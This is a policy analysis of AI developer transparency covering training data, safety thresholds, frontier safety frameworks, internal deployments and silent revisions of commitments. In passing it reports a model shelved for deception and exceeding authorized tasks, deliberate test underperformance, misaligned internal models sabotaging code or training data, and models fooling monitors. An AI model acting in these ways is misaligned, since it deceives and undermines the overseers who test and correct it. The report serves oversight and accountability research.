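Will Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that longer lists of training data wouldn't solve the problem, because they show what is in a dataset but not why. For example, companies don't explain how their crawlers find and prioritise new pages. Research on web crawling suggests that such choices can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites run by institutions. People whose communities are missing from the data can't contest these choices if they only have a list of what the developer included.

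Orr's earlier work gives this argument some support. Orr (2024) drew on interviews with dataset creators and found that datasets reflect their creators' personal judgments and trade-offs, within limits set by their institutions. Orr thinks that documentation written afterwards makes this improvised work look orderly and its choices inevitable. Lawsuits make companies still more guarded, and xAI is challenging California's law in court.

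The best reply is that people need the list of sources for purposes that a developer's reasons can't serve. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a statement to a US advisory committee, concedes that basic information about which sources went into which dataset won't bring full accountability, but maintains that other kinds of oversight depend on it. Knowing why a company wanted attractive pictures, for example, doesn't help the photographer if she can't find out whether it took hers. A list is also easier to check than reasons are. A site owner can compare a published domain name with the site's own record of visits by GPTBot, but nobody outside the company can confirm why an engineer preferred one source to another.

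Experience in California also counts against simply requiring developers to give reasons. State law already requires them to describe how their datasets serve the system's purpose. OpenAI answered that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world", which would be true of any language model. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy: Three Disclosure Fallacies* (2026) describes a "specification gap" between what a law is meant to achieve and the disclosures it requires. California's question about purpose has this gap. Orr is right that lists omit the important judgments, but a general request for a rationale is likely to produce more answers like OpenAI's. Developers would reveal more by reporting particular decisions and the measured effect of each.

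### Filtering

When Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, it disclosed that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

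Disclosing both the decision to filter and its effect lets readers judge how much the filter achieved. Removing cyberattack material doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the filtered model still scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, so the removal offset only a small part of the gain in hacking ability. If Moonshot had announced only the removal, many people would have assumed a much bigger effect.

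Outsiders with enough computing power can check part of this account by testing the filtered model, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4 (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). To confirm the 90.5% figure, they would also need the unfiltered version. A fuller disclosure would cover side effects, especially whether filtering made the model worse at ordinary programming or at defending computer systems.

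The Apertus team filtered out 8% of its English data and 4% of its non-English data to honour opt-outs, according to slides from CSCS (2026), the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Other developers can use these figures to estimate how much data they would lose under the same policy, though the figures don't show whether the loss made the model worse, or by how much.

The team also changed the training method to stop the model from reciting copyrighted text, leaving about one token in 50 out of the calculation of the model's errors. The model gets no practice at predicting those tokens, so it tends to get them wrong when repeating a long passage. The team reports that this technique, called Goldfish loss, prevents word-for-word memorisation of passages longer than 50 tokens. A publisher can test that claim by giving the model the opening of a book and seeing how far it continues correctly.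 The research paper, *Apertus*, also reports that the model kept its performance on other tasks.

### Mixture and synthetic data

Two developers can build quite different models from the same sources, for instance if one gives computer code a larger share of the data. The EU form doesn't reveal such differences. For languages, OpenAI reports "strong English coverage" in GPT-6 Astra's data, while the Apertus paper reports that about 40% of the original version's pretraining data was in languages other than English. A company choosing a model for customers in Poland would find a percentage more useful, ideally with a separate one for Polish.

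The Commission says that summaries should help such businesses assess the diversity of the data. Publishing rounded shares for major languages and broad categories, such as code, books and news, would do this without giving rivals full details of the training mix. OpenAI published similar information for GPT-3, although competition was weaker then.

It is useful to know which model generated synthetic data, because a model trained on that data can pick up the generating model's mistakes and habits. If a researcher finds the same odd error in two models, the disclosure shows whether one might have passed it to the other. It is also useful to know what the data is for. OpenAI says that it generates examples for safety training and for languages and tasks where specialised data is scarce. This would be more informative if OpenAI also said roughly how much of the data these examples made up,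 and whether it had tested the model with and without them.

### Behaviour and built-in instructions

The EU form requires a description of data that people created for later training. OpenAI's answer mentions experienced professionals who produced examples of office work. But the form has no field for the kinds of answer the developer rewarded, and California's 12 topics don't include this either. Developers disclose it, if at all, in a behaviour specification.

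A good specification lets readers see where a rule came from. In an archived privacy notice, Anthropic explained that it based an early version of its constitution partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included rules to protect the privacy of people who aren't public figures. Readers who think those rules are too strict or too weak can then criticize a specific text. As with filtering, the developer should also publish a measurement. For a privacy rule, this could be how often testers still got the model to reveal personal details.

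The EU form doesn't cover a developer's standing instructions to its model, because the Commission limited the form to training. Yet changing these instructions can change a product's behaviour overnight without retraining. A copy published at release may soon be out of date, so a dated record of each change would be more useful. A developer might reasonably withhold instructions that exist to stop misuse, while saying that it has done so.

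Developers also have to decide what "safe" means when they test a model, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Companies may publish the results, but no rule requires them to identify these decisions as choices they made. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, a common list of such decisions. Every developer would state what it chose for each one but remain free to choose differently from the others. Regulators could then see, for example, that one company had stopped testing for biological risk after the first reassuring result while another had kept looking for ways to make its model fail.

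## What must be disclosed for a safety threshold to be checkable?

Developers decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection by setting a threshold for danger, testing the model, and judging whether the results show that it has reached the threshold. If it has, they take the action they promised. An outsider who sees only the threshold and the final decision has to trust that the developer did the steps in between properly.

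### Capability and risk

Most frameworks use capability and risk thresholds in sequence, according to a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. A model reaches the capability threshold when it could enable extreme harm without further safeguards. The company then adds safeguards and uses the risk threshold to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model that could teach a novice to make a nerve agent may exceed the capability threshold but still be fit for release if its filters reliably block such requests and thieves can't steal its weights.

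To check a capability threshold, testers need to see what the model can do with its safeguards off. Checking a risk threshold also requires knowing how well those safeguards work and how well society could cope if they failed.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the wording of twelve frameworks as of December 2025. Anthropic's threshold for weapons such as bioweapons was the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", and its current CB-1 threshold is similar. OpenAI's was "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's was giving people with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional "expected harm at severe scale". A reader can tell what kind of danger each company has in mind, but not how much help is "significant" or "meaningful",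 or how much harm is "severe".

Companies describe their risk thresholds even more loosely. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate" it. Two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had passed.

### What an outsider needs

The threshold should be precise enough to settle such disagreements, and it has to include the baseline the company compares the model with. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline from 2021. A company can instead measure how much danger its model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while rivals with weaker safeguards carry on, but that a moving one allows "risk creep". Each new model may add only a little danger to the last, so that none ever reaches the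 threshold.

An outsider also needs to know how the company tested the model and how hard it tried to draw out the capability (elicitation). A model can score badly because it refused to answer, because testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or because it deliberately underperformed. The company should say whether it removed the model's refusals, what tools it supplied, how many attempts it allowed and whether it trained the model further for the task. Without those details, a low score might only mean that the testers tried less hard than a determined attacker would.

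Test results are also uncertain, so the company needs a rule for results close to the threshold. It should publish the rule before testing, or it could choose whichever rule gives the answer it wants.

Readers also need to know which person or committee decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and who can overrule that decision. If the model has crossed it, they need to know which safeguards the company will add, by when, and what it will do if they don't work. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the "High" level needed safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level also needed them during development, even if OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

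### A worked example

Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards if its model raises novices' success at a difficult laboratory task by at least 20 percentage points. It gives 50 novices ordinary internet access and another 50 the same access plus the model. Ten people (20%) succeed in the control group, and 19 (38%) succeed in the assisted group. The rise is 18 points, so the developer announces that the model is below the threshold.

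With groups this small, luck could easily have moved the result by several points. The usual approximation for the standard error, a measure of that luck, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 50) ≈ 0.089, or 8.9 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1 to about 35 points. The model may therefore have helped hardly at all or far more than the threshold allows. If every size of rise seemed equally likely before the trial, there is about a 40% chance that the true rise is 20 points or more.

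The company hasn't disclosed the rule its announcement depends on. The table shows three reasonable rules and, for each, how many people in the assisted group would have to succeed for the model to reach the threshold if the control group's score stayed at 10.

| The model has reached the threshold if | Successes needed | Outcome with 19 |
|---|---|---|
| any part of the interval is at or above 20 points | 12 | reached |
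| the best estimate is at or above 20 points | 20 | not reached |
| the whole interval is at or above 20 points | 29 | not reached |

The most cautious rule would require new safeguards if the assisted group had only two more successes than the control group. The most permissive would let the company proceed without new safeguards even if the assisted group had 28 successes, a rise of 36 percentage points. A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but it would need about 3,800 people in each group for an interval around an 18-point rise to exclude 20 points. Few companies could run a laboratory trial of that size, so most would need a rule for deciding what to do when the interval includes 20 points.

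The result also depends on elicitation and the choice of comparison. Under the middle rule, one more success would have put the model at the threshold. If one of the 31 people who failed did so because the model refused to answer a question, better elicitation would have changed the outcome. A different comparison could have lowered the result. If the control group had been able to use last year's model and 15 of them had succeeded, the rise would have been only 8 points, although the new model would be just as dangerous.

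Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its September model had reached CB-1, which was the more cautious conclusion. A reader would still want to know how much doubt Anthropic would accept and still decide that a model had not reached CB-1.

### How much of this the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One or two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, and two others reviewed the scores. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

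Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI was second at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Companies could improve a lot by copying one another, since a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. The table gives results for the criteria closest to the steps above.

| What the framework should contain | Result |
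|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in words | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta lead with 50% |
| Capability thresholds in numbers | eight companies score 10% or less |
| Elicitation that matches what a real attacker could do | OpenAI scores 90%, five companies score 0% |
| A schedule for testing | Anthropic scores 100%, seven companies score 10% or less |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | no company scores above 10% |
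| Reasons to think the safeguards keep risk low enough | Google DeepMind leads with 50%, six companies score 10% or less |
| A commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | four companies lead with 50% |
| A senior executive in charge of risk | Anthropic scores 75%, the median is 0% |

The best companies describe their testing fairly well but are much less clear about how good the safeguards have to be. The public would need to know this to check a decision to release a dangerous model.

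These scores measure what companies wrote, so Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could earn good marks for a threshold set far too high or a promise it didn't keep. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues also had a conflict of interest, because they did the work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. They disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether G42 was treated generously. Anthropic's 34% is out of date because the company has replaced its framework since the scoring (the next section covers such revisions).

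### The case for numbers

Stelling and colleagues want companies to state the greatest risk they will accept as a combination of probability and severity. If a company doesn't, it still accepts some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't see or criticize it. A number also makes it easier to notice when a company misses its own target. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds instead of only mentioning "significant" capabilities, so outsiders could compare its models against them. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and that xAI left them out of the final version in August.

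Some companies give numbers for how bad an outcome would have to be. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic used a lower human toll in a bill it circulated to US lawmakers in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if there was an imminent risk of it killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

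Readers can at least compare these figures and ask why OpenAI's are so much higher than xAI's. But neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept. Most people would want a company to treat a model with a one in ten chance of killing thousands of people very differently from one with a one in a million chance, even though the potential harm is equally severe.

The Frontier Model Forum's report explains why developers rarely give probabilities. Nuclear engineers can often estimate the risk of an accident from records of how often components have failed. AI developers have no comparable history of catastrophes, so their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do have often come from asking experts. A company that promised to keep the risk below one in 100,000 a year could not reliably tell whether it was keeping the promise. Microsoft defends its qualitative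 thresholds by saying they offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

This is a good reason not to rely on a single figure for the risk of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to leave numbers out of the rest of the framework. A company can count how many novices complete a task with the model's help and how often testers get past the model's filters. Stelling and colleagues suggest a target such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The company would have to say who attempted the jailbreaks and for how long, because skilled testers with more time will succeed more often.

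OpenAI has shown that a numerical capability threshold is possible even for an unfamiliar danger such as AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is reached when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. People can argue about what counts as a generation, but they can still see roughly how fast is too fast. Companies could publish similar numbers for what they can measure, and clearly label their estimates of overall risk as expert judgement.

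### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its top rating for cybersecurity danger, "Critical". Under the 2025 framework, a model is rated Critical if there is a real risk that it creates a "qualitatively new threat vector", a way of causing severe harm that nobody has seen before. The public can compare the rating with that definition and with a test by a government body.

In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models broke into a simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. The institute concluded that the result supports the "Critical" rating for both newer models.

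The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so a real company might be harder to attack. The institute had also turned off the models' safeguards. That is the right way to test a capability threshold, but the public can learn little from it about the risk threshold, which depends on how well the safeguards work.

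OpenAI's response to the rating is harder to check. Its 2025 framework required safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model and, as Stelling and colleagues note, included a commitment to "halt further development" at that level. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which has the same rating. To check whether OpenAI kept its commitment, an outsider would need to know which version of the framework applied, when OpenAI first judged that a model had reached the level, whether work stopped, and which safeguards it considered good enough to continue.

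The 2025 framework would help little with the last of these. OpenAI described its security measures for "High" models in some detail but not those for "Critical" ones, and Stelling and colleagues gave the framework only 10% for explaining how much security is enough. In this case, the public had good evidence that the model was dangerous but much less information for judging the response.

### A model OpenAI did not release

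OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

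Anyone could check that the model did not come out in October. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI takes its standards seriously, because shelving a model is expensive. But an outsider can't tell from this how much deception OpenAI would have accepted, how it measured deception, how far the model fell short, who decided, or whether commercial reasons played a part.

Stelling and colleagues found that the weakest part of companies' plans for reducing risk was their measures against loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes. The median score for these measures was 6%. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment "exploratory" and set no acceptable level of risk for them. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, partly because it listed what it would want to show about a misaligned model, such as that it can't carry out dangerous tasks alone. But these goals did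 not include a measurable pass mark.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The most useful disclosure would be the results of the same alignment tests for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2, with the pass mark for each. Readers could then tell whether the later model was better behaved or the standard had changed. OpenAI could do this without publishing the test questions, which it may want to keep secret so that future models aren't trained on them.

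### Models used only inside the company

Staff may keep using a model that the developer has decided not to release. Developers use their strongest models to write code, run experiments and produce training data, so a model can affect its successors before the public hears of it. If it is misaligned, it could plant flaws in code or corrupt the next model's training data. Outsiders also can't check thresholds for automated research from released models alone. To apply OpenAI's threshold of a fifth of the time, for example, they would need to know when the company built each internal model and how capable it was.

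OpenAI itself has argued for more openness about AI systems that do research. In September 2026 it announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes the company's view that the public needs to understand how such systems "are driving research progress" inside developers. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, information about this currently depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

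*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of disclosures in four categories. The proposal also covers publicly available models if the developer relies on them for sensitive internal work, such as training or testing other models.

Disclosures about capabilities would cover how an internal model relates to public ones, how it scores on tests of research skill, and how much of the company's internal computing goes to such models. Disclosures about usage would cover which tasks the models do, whether they typically work for minutes or days without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. On safety mitigations, the company would describe how it monitors the models and whether it has tried to get a model to fool the monitors. On governance, it would disclose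 who has access, which uses it prohibits, and what it plans to do if a model behaves in worrying ways.

If a company published all this, rivals might learn its strategy and feel pressure to copy it, for example by moving much of their own computing to internal research. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries, delaying some details and giving the most sensitive figures only to regulators or outside assessors under confidentiality agreements. They accept that a company's reputation could still suffer if regulators disliked what they saw. That risk is also a reason to require disclosure, because a company with poor oversight of its internal models has the most to gain from keeping quiet.

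The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that companies voluntarily share information on automated research and that Congress pass a transparency law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), details how compulsory reporting might work. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on October 26 that a framework from ARI would let the US government look more closely at AI's part in developing new models.

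The blueprint would apply to companies that have trained or begun to train a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change in how far they have automated their research. ARI based this timetable on the reports that companies listed on US stock markets must file.

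ARI wants the reports to rely mainly on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing that goes to AI systems working autonomously. Companies' own estimates of how many researchers their AI is equivalent to would only supplement these figures. Companies would also report what share of the AI's work humans examine. If a model made 10,000 changes to a company's code in a week and staff examined 200, the company would report 2%. That figure is easy to audit but doesn't show whether the staff understood what they were approving. ARI therefore adds a test of meaningful oversight, which includes whether people can step in before the company uses the AI's work and whether the amount of work leaves them time to check it properly.

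The public would see much less than the government. ARI would require companies to publish summaries only of their safety, evaluation and oversight information, because it considers that information less commercially sensitive. The government would also publish an annual report combining the companies' figures. A reader might therefore learn how a particular company supervises its internal models, but would have to rely on the government to notice if that company had passed its own threshold for automated research.

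## Can outsiders tell when a developer changes its safety commitments?

To check whether a company kept a promise, outsiders need to know what the promise was at the time. Safety frameworks change often. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The ninth was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Someone who reads only the latest version won't know whether earlier thresholds were stricter.

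Most readers rely on the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. After comparing versions of two frameworks, Stelling and colleagues pointed out that without such an account, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has fixed a badly designed commitment or weakened it. Louis Yiven Zhu measured how much these accounts leave out in *Silent Revision* (2026).

### Tracing 710 commitments

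Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published at least two labelled versions, and Zhu traced twelve of their revisions in detail. These contained 710 commitments, defined as statements that bind a company to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may".

For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. This included changing "we will" to "we may", but not rewording a sentence without changing its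 force.

Zhu then checked each material change against the company's account. Zhu counted a change as announced if someone who read only the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For instance, Meta's changelog recorded that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". A change counted as partly announced if the company mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve, but it told readers only that it was "adjusting the update cadence". A change counted as silent if the company mentioned neither the commitment nor its group.

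### The silent revision rate

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader couldn't identify from the company's account. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

lenient rate = silent changes / material changes

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / material changes

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 unannounced. The lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes, is 30% (118 of 392). The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced ones, is 64% (252 of 392).

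| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
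| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% |

The strict rate suits a reader who has only the company's account, while the lenient rate suits an auditor who will read both versions and needs only a hint about where to look. Counting by section of the framework instead of by single commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%, because a whole section counts as announced if one change in it was announced.

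The other four revisions were xAI's. Zhu found no account of any of them, so xAI has no rate, which makes it look better than it should. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall rates to 43% and 71%. In one of these changes, in June 2026, xAI dropped its promise to deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50%. It replaced this with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk.

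Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta narrowed the scope of its framework while keeping the label "version 1.1". The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, and the replacement covered only those that would exceed them.

### More commitments, but weaker ones

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. In 230 cases (75%), they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Zhu counts a change that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others as a weakening, but excluding those changes only lowers the share to 70%.

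The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. Counting them, weakenings make up 48% of material changes. Meta alone added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision. A framework can therefore get longer and cover more subjects while its existing commitments weaken.

Some of the changes that weakened commitments may have been sensible. In 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between its full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had forced staff to run tests often instead of improving them. Stelling and colleagues add that a company may simplify its public text while making its internal process stricter, or do the reverse.

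Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent (130 of 187), compared with 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). Under the lenient standard, the rates were almost the same, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to omit a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

Much of this gap comes from Google DeepMind's update to version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Without that update, the gap shrinks by about half, to 9 percentage points. Google clearly announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened the framework and none of the six that weakened it. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall, which fits Zhu's count, but people who read only Google's list of changes would not have learned that Google had weakened anything.

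### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included a promise to pause training if a model became too capable for the company's existing security. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which makes delays depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if the company clearly has the lead and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its closest competitors can make such a case and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Many of the stricter measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

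Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. The first was that its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. The second reason was that governments had been slow to act, and the third was that a single company might find the safeguards for future models impossible to implement. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The policy also says that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

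Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pause commitment, so people could argue about the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* both reported it, and Mint quoted Jared Kaplan's view that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who supported the change, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the abandoned commitments as a question of whether people could trust the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than keeping promises the company wouldn't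 follow, but raised the concern that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Other changes in the same revision were much harder to find. The table compares four of them with what Anthropic told readers.

| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| pause training until security is strong enough | delay only in certain competitive situations | explained the change at length |
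| reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective computation or six months of improvements | publish a risk report every three to six months | gave the new schedule but didn't mention dropping the fourfold trigger |
| keep a list of capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | no such commitment | no mention |
| plan independent checks of the security programme | moved to a separate compliance document, in different words | no mention |

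In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic also promises to record in the changelog how each update differs from the previous version. In the changelog entry for version 3.0 itself, Anthropic calls the update a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. For version 2.0, it had described the main changes one by one.

A long explanation of a revision does not replace a list of its changes. By Zhu's count, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words and Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 to 358, yet the shorter account left a smaller share of the changes unclear. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate tended to fall as accounts listed more separate items, but eight cases are too few to establish a pattern.

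### Google DeepMind's missing number

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) had a threshold for models that speed up AI research. A model reached this threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the model must have "been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates".

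The "2x" was only an example, and under Zhu's rules a change to an example isn't material if the rule stays the same. But Google also dropped the fixed period for comparison. Suppose the pace of progress was 1.5 times the 2020 to 2024 average in 2025 and twice that average in 2026. The 2026 pace would meet the old example exactly, but if "historical rates" includes 2025, Google could compare 2026 with 2025 alone and report a rise of only a third. Dropping "can" loosened the threshold further, since a model that could speed up research no longer reaches the threshold until someone has used the model that way.

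Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu therefore counts the change as partly announced, although few readers would guess from "sharpened" that Google had removed a number. Google did not restore the number in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026.

### How reliable the count is

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first pass, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 rows. Three fresh runs of the same model then produced codes that differed from some of Zhu's, so Zhu re-examined 249 rows and had Claude code them again without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

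Anthropic's models helped judge Anthropic's own revisions, which account for 165 of the 392 changes. This is awkward, but it can't explain the main result, because the strict rate for the other companies alone is 66%.

The strict rate is also more robust than the lenient one. Zhu's re-examination and the review that followed lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, but they cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The codes from the two models that coded the sample often differed from Zhu's on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, and agreement fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The models' codes still gave strict rates of 52% and 55% on the sample, close to the 58% from Zhu's codes.

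Zhu designed the codebook, expected to find silent changes and settled the disputed cases, so the checks mostly show that Zhu's rules give consistent results. Someone using different rules might get different results. For example, Zhu counts the loss of a general pause commitment in Anthropic's version 2.0 as a silent weakening. But Anthropic wrote in that version's changelog that it was "maintaining" its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and version 2.2 still had a narrower promise to pause. A reader could reasonably call this a disagreement about what the new text meant. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so anyone can dispute individual cases.

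Nobody has measured the same rate in another industry, so 64% may be unusually high or ordinary. The rate also counts every material change equally, whether it affects a pause in training or the schedule of an internal meeting.

The study can't show that companies meant to hide anything. People who write a changelog may describe the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest. Zhu argues that accidental omissions wouldn't make weakenings less visible than strengthenings, and that this gap is consistent with organisations advertising what makes them look good. But the gap almost disappears under the lenient standard, so it is weak evidence for that explanation. Staff may also simply be keener to write about new measures.

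### Reasons and lists

California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The EU code calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company can give a good general reason for a revision without listing the commitments it altered.

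A developer can explain a change without making its effect clear. In June 2026, Anthropic recorded in the changelog of its separate compliance framework that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from this whether the threshold went up or down.

Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Meta's line about high-risk models is already close to an entry in such a list. A redline, which marks every deletion and insertion, would also meet the requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, including all four after version 3.0. Zhu assigns these revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, and tested this on the update from 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed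 all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear.

A redline doesn't show which edits matter or whether they strengthen or weaken a commitment, and in a complete rewrite like version 3.0 nearly every line would be marked. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) places two versions of a sample framework side by side, which makes a new section on changelogs easy to spot but leaves readers to judge the many smaller rewordings. A list of changes can leave some out, because the company chooses what to include. Publishing both would let readers start with the list and search the redline for anything the company had omitted. The old versions also have to stay online. When Zhu looked for the three earlier versions of Anthropic's compliance framework, the company had withdrawn them, so nobody could check its changelog against the text.

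## Which disclosures does the law require, and are the rules enforced?

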